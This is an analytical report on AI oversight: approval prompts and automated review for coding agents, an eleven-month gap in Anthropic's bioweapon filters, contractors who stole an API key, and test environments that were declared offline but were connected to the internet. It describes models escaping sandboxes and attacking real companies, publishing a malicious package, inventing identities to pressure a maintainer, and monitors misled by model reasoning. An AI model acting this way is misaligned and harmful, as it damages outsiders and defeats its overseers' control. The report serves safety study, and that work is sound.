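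Asking a human reviewer to approve more actions can lead to worse outcomes when the reviewer's attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the second provides more oversight but a worse outcome.

### Bar-code checks in five hospitals

Hospitals have used a similar control for much longer. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans bar codes on the medication and the patient's wristband. A computer compares them with the order and warns of a mismatch, but the nurse can override the warning by entering a reason. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied this check at five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses give medication, interviewed staff, attended meetings, took part in a formal analysis of how the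 process could fail, and examined a month of override records from four of the hospitals.

In records covering 307,698 doses, nurses overrode the medication check for 10.3% of doses and the patient check in 4.2% of cases. The researchers also identified 15 kinds of workaround. Nurses attached copies of patients' bar codes to doorjambs, carts or their own belt rings and scanned those instead of the wristbands. Some muted the alarms. When a high-risk drug needed a second nurse's confirmation, that nurse sometimes confirmed it without looking at the drug.

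Koppel and colleagues found 31 kinds of cause for nurses' workarounds of bar-code medication scanning, and few of them were carelessness. Patients chewed their wristbands, scanner batteries died, and computer carts didn't fit into rooms. The pharmacy might send two 20-milligram tablets when the scanner would accept only one 40-milligram tablet. Labels reminding staff to scan covered some of the bar codes and made them unreadable. Nurses attributed about 93% of the medication overrides to failed scans and missing or unreadable codes.

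Overriding a barcode scan may be the right response to a torn label, whereas a nurse who scans a copy of the barcode on the doorjamb is using a workaround that leaves a normal record. An approval log has the same weakness, since it records careless and careful clicks the same way. The study did not measure how many patients the workarounds harmed.

The bar-code check was still useful. Over a later year at four of the hospitals, nurses apparently changed what they were doing in response to 23,828 mismatch warnings, or nearly four per 1,000 scans. That is about eight times as often as the developer in the example meets a harmful action. The nurse's computer can also check the drug against an order, whereas the developer has only a command and a memory of what they asked for. Approval prompts are therefore probably harder to use well than bar-code warnings.

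Koppel and colleagues concluded that telling staff to "do it right" is not enough, and that following the procedure should be easier than working around it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, suggests that warnings won't make people review approval prompts closely either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, so heavier use alone does not seem to explain it.

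### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions on full automatic approval, and that this had risen to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong, so more automatic approval may not mean less oversight.

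Following the whole task and intervening when needed could be as safe as approving every step, or safer. A person who does this may notice a problem that no single prompt reveals. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

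However, most interruptions seem to be about getting the work done. In Anthropic's sample, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). Preventing damage was not among the five common reasons Anthropic lists. By contrast, 34% of developers in Wu and colleagues' study said they stepped in when an agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. But developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely than the rest to often approve some type of action without close review (61% against 67%).

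Another weakness of Anthropic's comparison is that it included only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025. Anyone with 750 sessions by the following February had therefore averaged about five a day, and may have worked differently from the start. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that the default settings pushed new users towards approving each step.

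Watching an agent also works only if the person reacts in time, and a command that deletes a database can finish before anybody reads it. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic calls this supervision fallible because users have to be technical and attentive enough to notice that an agent is going off track. It expects noticing to become harder as people run several agents at once.

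The interruption rate alone can't show whether users are watching for danger. A better test would randomly assign experienced users, working on their own projects, either to approve each step or to watch, and then show both groups a harmless imitation of a dangerous command. Researchers would count how many people stopped it before it would have taken effect. Existing logs could also show whether users interrupt much more often when an agent attempts something harmful than when it does routine work, as they should if they are watching for danger. Following the same users from their first session to their 750th would show whether experience changes their behavior or whether heavy users were different from the start.

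For now, the planted-command experiment is good evidence that step-by-step approval is often a formality. Nobody has published a comparable figure for watching the agent. Watching may well be as safe as approving each step, but that is a low standard if approval stops only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

### Automated review

In August 2026 Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A fast check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one reasons about them before deciding. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness prompts the user.

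This classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to its testers, and 83% of 52 real cases from inside the company in which Claude had overstepped. According to Anthropic, when it missed one of these real cases, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If these rates applied to the developer's 50,000 prompts, it would stop about 22 of the 25 harmful actions and about 200 harmless ones. Roughly nine in ten blocks would be mistakes, but most would only require a retry.

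Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

An outside test gave much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on tasks such as cleaning up old files. The automated reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex.

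The difference probably comes from the kind of action. Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, while 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the outside test broke a limit that the user had never stated, such as deleting only one's own files. Automated reviewers clearly benefit from a written limit to check actions against. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limit, the reviewers approved only 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions. The researchers wrote these sentences from the answer key, so ordinary users would do less well.

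Anthropic sensibly cautions that automated review does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, but nobody can review 200 prompts a day that carefully.

### Asking about fewer things

A sandbox can remove many approval prompts, because the agent needs permission only to go beyond it. Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut these prompts by 84%, which would reduce the developer's 200 a day to 32. A sandbox also protects against a user who has been fooled. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude malicious instructions, and Claude sent out the employee's login credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The employee would probably have approved the steps if asked, but a sandbox that blocked access to the credentials would have stopped the theft.

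Another option is to ask users to approve a plan instead of each step, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists among the ways to reduce fatigue. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. People evidently engage more with plans, though they may reject them for reasons unrelated to safety. Approving a sensible plan also doesn't prevent the agent from running a harmful command while carrying out the plan.

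Organisations could also require approval only for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the tool calls agents make through its API are irreversible. If that share applied to the developer's prompts, the developer would see 1.6 a day and could spend about 20 minutes on each in the same 33 minutes. If all the harmful actions were irreversible, one prompt in 16 would be harmful instead of one in 2,000. The real improvement would be smaller because the 0.8% includes many tool calls that would never have needed a prompt. Anthropic also used a model to make the estimate, so it may be inaccurate.

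The software also has to recognise which actions are irreversible. A deleted file can be restored if there is a backup, but uploading customer data to the wrong server can't be undone, even though it may look routine. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing in the prompt whether the user can recover from an action, but that information has to be correct. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a classifier that sorted tools by consequences such as spending or deleting. When Yan simulated a ban on each type of action, the classifier let through 14% of the tools the ban should have stopped.

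Fewer approval prompts don't guarantee better decisions. Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. Participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. In a second group, a model handled eight routine actions and left the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. That group blocked 53.9%. A third group wrote rules in advance and blocked still fewer, mainly because they usually chose "ask me" and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

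More than a third of the actions went too far, so the rarity of such actions can't explain why people approved them. Some approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. But even among people who approved every action, 35% let it read private messages and 35% let it permanently delete an old timesheet. An organisation that relies on approval for irreversible actions should therefore occasionally send its reviewers harmless test commands to find out how many they catch.

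## Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, off on one channel for eleven months

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms.

### The commitments of May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its policy therefore required stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3.

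Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes these protections. The main one is a set of classifiers that read the user's messages and the model's answers in real time and block dangerous content. Anthropic also trained the model itself to refuse requests for such content. It planned to run more powerful classifiers on conversations afterwards, when checks can be slower and more thorough. It offered outsiders up to $26,000 for a *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards, and paid firms to watch for jailbreaks and stolen access keys on black markets.

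Anthropic could exempt some users from the blocking classifiers if their legitimate work required it. It said it vetted these users manually, checking whether the organisation was legitimate and complied with Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected information. Anthropic (2026) still publishes an October 2024 plan that calls this vetting a "compensating control", meaning one that makes up for the missing filter. The policy in force in 2025 required controls that gave equivalent assurance, such as vetting combined with monitoring and logging.

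Anthropic interpreted its policy as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, not perfect filters. It expected an attacker to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. It predicted that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It considered a classifier outage that let harmful answers through to be worse than a day with such a jailbreak, and expected outages to be rare.

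The classifiers did fairly well in tests. In a public contest against an earlier version, 339 people got past them on the first question, but only four got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours. The version Anthropic was about to release blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks that outside testers had used against an early version. However, these tests measured only how well the classifiers judged the text that reached them, and did not check how much of the traffic reached them.

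Anthropic made two other commitments about coverage. It said it would inventory its deployed models across "surfaces", the different ways of reaching a model, and assess whether it could still provide classifiers, access controls and monitoring on them. It also said it continually tested whether its safeguards performed consistently across product surfaces. These commitments were well suited to finding a channel without filters, as long as the inventory was complete.

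### 50,000 people on an unfiltered channel

Anthropic says that in human feedback, a model writes several responses to a prompt and reviewers evaluate them for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and accuracy. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the vast majority of people on these platforms could hold open-ended conversations with the models. This access makes filters important, since they would matter little if reviewers only rated answers to prompts that Anthropic had chosen.

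Anthropic disclosed the gap in its *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026. The roughly 50,000 people had generated around 133 million exchanges, or about 2,660 each. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic admits that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for, such as individuals with limited resources. It adds that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026. A job in red-teaming, which involves deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses, would have given the attacker access.

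Anthropic could have found the gap at any time from May 2025 with a complete inventory of surfaces. Either it left the feedback platforms out of its inventory, or it listed them and nobody checked whether the classifiers ran there. The first explanation is more likely, because Anthropic now writes that its February 2026 report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The 2025 commitment's reference to product surfaces may have contributed, because feedback platforms are not sold as products and an engineer could have tested every product surface without checking them.

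Anthropic's February report, the *Risk Report* (2026), listed who could use the models without filters: up to 10,000 people at a large life sciences company, people with US security clearances using a government version of Claude, and a few hundred other users. Anthropic had tightened the rules in November 2025 so that large organisations got exemptions for particular employees rather than for everybody. The report didn't mention that five times as many people as the life sciences company could exempt also had unfiltered access. In Hollnagel's terms, the list of exemptions described the work as Anthropic imagined it.

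The 2025 safeguards report also considered seven ways for an attacker to get sustained help, from using a public jailbreak to stealing the model itself. None involved taking a job at a vendor. The closest was abuse of a trusted user's exemption, which Anthropic thought unlikely because it vetted trusted users and monitored what they did. The contractors were in effect exempt too, but Anthropic did not vet or monitor them this way.

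### One setting for blocking and logging

The cause was a setting, or flag, that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The published accounts suggest this sequence:

1. A contractor sent a message through a feedback platform, and the request carried the internal-use flag.
2. Because of the flag, the system did not block anything, whatever the message or the answer contained.
3. The flag also switched off the logging, so no record of dangerous content reached the people or systems that would have reviewed it.
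4. Anybody who looked at the classifier's records saw no warnings from the feedback platforms, as they would have if all the conversations had been harmless.

A setting that turns off blocking has good uses, and Anthropic's 2024 plan gives safety testing as an example. A red-teamer who wants to know whether the model itself will refuse a request learns little if a classifier stops the request first. There is much less reason for the same setting to turn off logging, because log entries don't interfere with the test.

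*Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, an engineering blog post, identifies the shared setting as the design fault and recommends that logging stay on even when blocking is off. With logging on, the first red-teaming exercise on the platforms would probably have alerted Anthropic that blocking was off. Because logging was off too, Anthropic had no evidence that the control was missing.

Anthropic's other checks were poorly suited to detecting the gap. More than 100 outside hackers a month tried to defeat the filters for a bounty, but they worked on a separate version of the model that Anthropic had set up with the filters on. They could therefore find weaknesses in the filters but not a channel that bypassed them. By February, Anthropic had also given less priority to its later, slower monitoring because it had not found the results actionable enough.

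An overall coverage figure would not have helped either. If Anthropic's models had handled 20 billion other exchanges over the same period (an invented number), all of them passing through the classifiers, overall coverage would still have been 99.3%, even though coverage on the feedback platforms was zero.

If one system had counted the exchanges that the models answered on each channel and another had counted those that the classifiers examined, the gap would have been easy to see on the first day, because the platforms handled about 400,000 exchanges a day on average. The engineering blog recommends this sort of comparison, along with regular test messages that the filter should block. Both methods need a list of channels, though, and Anthropic's own list of risks omitted this one. It would be safer to build the list from the records of the computers that run the models, since every channel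 has to use those computers.

### Searching the transcripts afterwards

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could look for misuse after it found the gap. It could not do the same for the unmonitored agents that deleted jobs on its cluster. Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content.

Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and a random 30 of the red-teaming ones. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning that the information could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

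The result is reassuring about the 62. If a contractor with no reason to ask about weapons had openly sought help with one, Sonnet 5 would probably have flagged the conversation and a person would have read it. Anthropic concludes that the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it expects attackers to need sustained help.

The review is weaker evidence about red-teamers. Anthropic considers a red-teaming job a likely way for an attacker to get access, yet staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. At 95% confidence, finding nothing in a random 30 is compatible with up to about 34 concerning transcripts among the 378. Reading all of them would have taken a few more days at most, but it might not have settled the matter, because an attacker in that job would ask many of the same questions as an honest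 colleague. To tell them apart, investigators would need to know what each exercise had asked people to do and whether anyone had gone beyond it.

The review also depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Reading a random sample of the unflagged ones would not reveal much, because misuse would be extremely rare. If staff read 3,000 and found nothing, the true share could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or 10,000 out of 10 million. A better test is to hide known harmful conversations among the real ones. If Sonnet 5 flagged 95 out of 100 planted conversations, a real case of similar difficulty would have had about a 95% chance of being flagged.

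Harder cases include a project split across many short conversations, each harmless when read alone. Anthropic's argument from short conversations is weaker here, and it acknowledged in its 2025 report that somebody might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without further help. Transcripts cannot show what a person later did with an answer.

How much harm an unfiltered model could do is also uncertain. In a trial described in the February report, participants spent two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet, but every participant's plan contained critical failures. The contractors' models probably gave less help than the one in the trial, because they were still trained to refuse harmful requests. But Anthropic had introduced the classifiers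 because widely known jailbreaks could get around that training in most models.

### Contractors with an API key

A second incident involved the same platforms. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few people working for its data-labelling vendors had exploited a security flaw to get an API key, the credential that lets software use a model. They used the key to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time.

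The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of them, Mythos Preview was accessible through it with no classifiers blocking biological content. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It says nobody took the model itself, reached customer data or broke into its core networks. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that Anthropic reviewed the logs. The writer thinks it unlikely that anybody used the access for biological weapons, and worries more that somebody collected the model's answers to train a competing model.

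This is probably the incident that reached the press in April. Fortune (2026) described a report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had used Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them worked for a contractor. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had confirmed it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April and Fortune's article appeared on 23 April, which fits the two weeks.

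The contractors who took the key got around an access control, while the 50,000 people on the feedback platforms didn't have to. The missing filters made the theft more serious, because the contractors had unauthorized access to a powerful model without its biological safeguards. Both problems ended in April, so the investigation of the key may have led Anthropic to the larger problem of the missing filters.

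### The corrected rating and other unknown gaps

In February, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would contribute to a catastrophe with known types of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". In August, it retroactively raised that rating to low. Neither rating has a number attached, so outsiders can't tell how large the change is. The correction is unusual because Anthropic changed its assessment of a past period, not just the present.

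rud.is calls this a "quiet" retroactive downgrade. That is a little harsh for a change that Anthropic published and explained, but it did get less attention than it deserved. Most press coverage concentrated on a different rating in the same report, for harm from misaligned models, which had also risen from very low to low. The Next Web considers the biological gap the most serious thing in the document.

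Anthropic gives more weight to what the gap implies about its other controls than to any harm it caused. It writes that there is now an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This reasoning is sound, and an example with invented numbers shows that the effect can be large. Suppose Anthropic had been 80% confident that its checks would catch nine in ten gaps within eleven months, and had given the other 20% to the possibility that they would catch only one in ten. After one gap went undetected for eleven months, its confidence in the better catch rate should fall from 80% to about 31%. The chance that the checks would miss another gap for just as long rises from 26% to 65%.

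Closing a gap also leaves one fewer, and a company that has just had a scare will probably search harder for others. So the true risk may have fallen in April even as Anthropic raised its estimate, which had been too low. Anthropic's pessimism is more convincing given the other failures it disclosed that summer. For example, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* found that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during tests.

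Thezvi agrees that Anthropic is worrying about the right thing. If somebody claimed to have got past the classifiers, thezvi thinks there would be a good chance they had gone around them without a jailbreak. Anthropic's bounty rewards people for attacking the filter, and by February it paid up to $45,000 for a jailbreak. A similar reward for finding a channel where the filter doesn't run might be better value.

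### Credit and criticism for the disclosure

Anthropic did not have to reveal most of this. It says it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. Thezvi had expected the company to have made mistakes at least as bad, but not to disclose them, and came away with a moderately better opinion of it. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Comparing companies only by the failures they admit would therefore rank Anthropic unfairly low.

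The main criticism, made by Thezvi, is that such mistakes often last a long time and affect many people before anyone notices. No company will prevent every wrongly set flag, but Anthropic had published a document in the same month the gap opened that described the check that would have found this one. The gap was still open after a full risk report nine months later.

Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for the transcript review. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request an external review of the risk reports, but it did not request one for the August report. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers that report's section on misaligned models, not the one on biological weapons. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report,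 and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. An outside reviewer with access to the transcripts could read the other 348 flagged red-teaming conversations and measure how often Sonnet 5 misses harmful content, without publishing anything dangerous.

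## Test environments declared offline but connected to the internet

In seven test runs that came to light in the summer of 2026, Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access when they did. The models then broke into the systems of real organisations. Two companies could have checked that the models were offline, but neither noticed that they were not, whereas the gap in the biological-weapons filters arose inside one company.

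The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a target machine to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Developers use these exercises to measure how well a model can hack before they release it. They switch off the filters that normally block hacking, because the filters would hide what the model can do. The test environment's isolation then has to keep the model away from real systems.

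### From January to September

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during a test |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic later found first |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching its own records and stops all cybersecurity evaluations |
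| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its evaluation partner and the three affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first account |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes an assessment of all four |

Anthropic began looking for similar incidents because OpenAI (2026) had announced that its models had escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Within a day, it found evidence in existing transcripts of incidents that had gone unnoticed since as early as April. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

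In four runs that made up one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that had the same name as a real one. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real company and got into a database of live records. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 outside systems installed it within about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application, then concluded that its target was real and stopped. It may have stopped by chance, because it carried on in most of Anthropic's replays from that point.

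### What 141,006 counts

Anthropic reported in July that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs because Claude could have obtained internet access during them. It found three incidents involving six runs in total, or about one run in 23,500.

That fraction understates how often a connected model attacks strangers, because the 141,006 runs include some that had no live connection. If only 600 of them had been connected (an invented number), the rate would have been one in 100.

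The list was also incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR to review. These runs included the fourth incident, by then about seven months old. In that run, the early version of Opus 4.6 found that its target was unreachable and tried to abort the task but could not. It tried to abort seven more times later in the run.

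Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many evaluations unrelated to hacking and the logs of helper agents. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The scan is much better evidence than the July search, mainly because it depended less on assumptions about where to look. It is weaker evidence about how many cases it would miss. It found all four known incidents, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a method that catches only about half of such cases, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could run a search this large.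 A smaller company with the same fault might never discover it.

### Two companies and one network setting

Irregular, an outside evaluation company, built the environments, and Anthropic wrote the prompt stating that Claude had no internet access. In July Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and said that neither had known about it.

Anthropic doesn't describe the misunderstanding further, but each company could have relied on the other to check the environment. Anthropic could have assumed that Irregular, a specialist in test environments, had disconnected this one from the internet. Irregular could have assumed that Anthropic, which knew the model and had written the prompt, would make sure the environment matched the prompt. Each assumption is reasonable as long as the other company is checking. Snook found a similar mutual reliance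 among the units over Iraq.

Relying on each other's checks can reduce safety more than companies might expect. Suppose two companies each catch 90% of bad configurations when they check. If both always check, independently, together they miss 1%. If each checks only half the time because it counts on the other, each catches 45%, and together they miss about 30%.

Either company could have found the fault with a simple test, such as trying to load a public web page before each run. At two seconds per run, testing all 141,006 runs would have taken about 78 hours of computer time. But the test would have to cover every machine the model could reach. Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during the exercise, so a test from its starting point alone might have missed the connection.

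The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reports that a Meta model also broke into a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Meta said that Irregular had incorrectly allowed the model internet access, and Anthropic said its three cases involved the same misconfiguration. Irregular says it has resolved the issues and is developing standards for safe testing. One mistake by a shared contractor can affect several developers, but a proper check by any of them could have protected the rest.

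Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This is a sensible rule for any organisation that hires an evaluator, because it avoids situations where each side expects the other to do a check.

### What the false statement did to the models

Telling Claude that it had no internet access would have been harmless in a sealed environment, but because this one was connected, the claim gave the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic later showed the outputs from Mythos 5's run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

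Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as its developers intend. It changed its mind in September and now thinks that the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It also regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

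The best evidence for the new view comes from replays in which Anthropic edited what Mythos 5 saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention the possibility, but did not significantly change its actions. Adding a line that said the host was live stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route in every replay, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to publish it. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time three steps later.

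Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended, and this is probably right. But the model's behaviour affects how much damage an open connection does. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are uncertain because the simulation software actively pushed the models toward bad behaviour. Even so, the lower rates are still too high for a better-behaved model to replace network isolation.

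### Internet access granted on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar accident with a different cause. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of hacking exercises with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to let them download tools and to match what a capable human attacker could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

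AISI had not declared the environment offline, so there was no isolation to enforce. The network settings matched the plan, but the plan was mistaken. AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Unlike the rule at Alaska Airlines, which had changed gradually, AISI's rule stayed the same while the models became more capable.

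AISI had not specifically told the agents to keep away from outsiders, because it had previously been unclear that trained models needed such instructions. In some runs, an error in the task prompt also led the agent to believe it could not succeed without exceeding its scope.

The actions ran from 25 to 28 July, starting four days after OpenAI's public warning. On the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. Three days is a long time for an agent to disturb strangers, but Anthropic's incidents went undetected for months.

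AISI is adding finer network controls to its hacking exercises and will require staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. AISI needed to set a limit on this access, unlike Anthropic, which already had one but needed to verify it.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) finds three conditions common to the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI: some safety filters were off, there was some path to the internet, and nobody was monitoring the runs in real time.

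### OpenAI on keeping constraints in force

OpenAI had described its test environment as "highly isolated". The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and could itself reach the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in this service and used them to reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had tested and validated the environment beforehand.

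In July, this was largely a case of models defeating a working control. But the declared isolation had already failed at least once, in late May, when an OpenAI team saw unintended internet access. On 5 July security staff took the package service offline after agents had compromised it, and they blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders handling the July response did not know how significant the earlier activity was.

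OpenAI warns in its technical report that "it is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once", an invariant being a property that must always remain true. It says gaps appear later because people make mistakes, several apparently unrelated changes combine over days or weeks, and engineers change a system without realising that it matters for security. OpenAI recommends that organisations continuously use their own AI agents to try to break these guarantees.

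OpenAI's comment about scale concerns only the difficulty of ensuring that every task can be solved as intended, which the company attributes to unstable infrastructure, subtle misconfigurations and the size of its training runs. This difficulty also matters for containment, because agents look for other routes when the intended one is blocked. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there.

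Continuous testing should work well against accidental changes, such as a network rule that somebody loosens and forgets to restore. It is less reliable against unknown flaws, since a testing agent that finds no way out may have missed one. OpenAI is therefore also adding separate layers of isolation, so that escaping from one does not give an agent internet access. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their testing environments.

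### Repairs and outside reviews

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Since April it had been running a company-wide security effort and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It had also set its own computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. But the effort left out evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

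Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them with new practices, which it also follows internally:

- Evaluators verify the isolation before every evaluation. The only outside connection allowed by default is to the model itself.
- Before the real runs, they have the model try to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- They confirm that the exercise can be solved.
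- They list in the prompt which systems and actions are in scope.
- They monitor each run as it happens and end it if the agent leaves that scope.

Anthropic also wants evaluators to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if the network is actually open, when a claim would be false and may mislead the model. But the replays showed that a model may stop following an instruction after a few steps, so the network still has to be closed.

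For its internal tests, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an action when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. A separate monitor that reads transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, it flagged about half. Bhardwaj and colleagues had found the same fault in their harness, where checks relied on information from what they were checking.

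Anthropic has asked each outside evaluator to commit to these practices, but a commitment to verify isolation is also a declared limit and can fail in the same way the original isolation did. Anthropic could ask for the connection test result before each evaluation, or run the test itself.

Outside reviewers have focused on the models. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a report on OpenAI's incident after three of their researchers had worked at the company's offices for six days. According to IST, METR said its part would answer specific questions and would not comprehensively investigate root causes. AISI also planned a METR review but was still settling the review's scope when it published its account.

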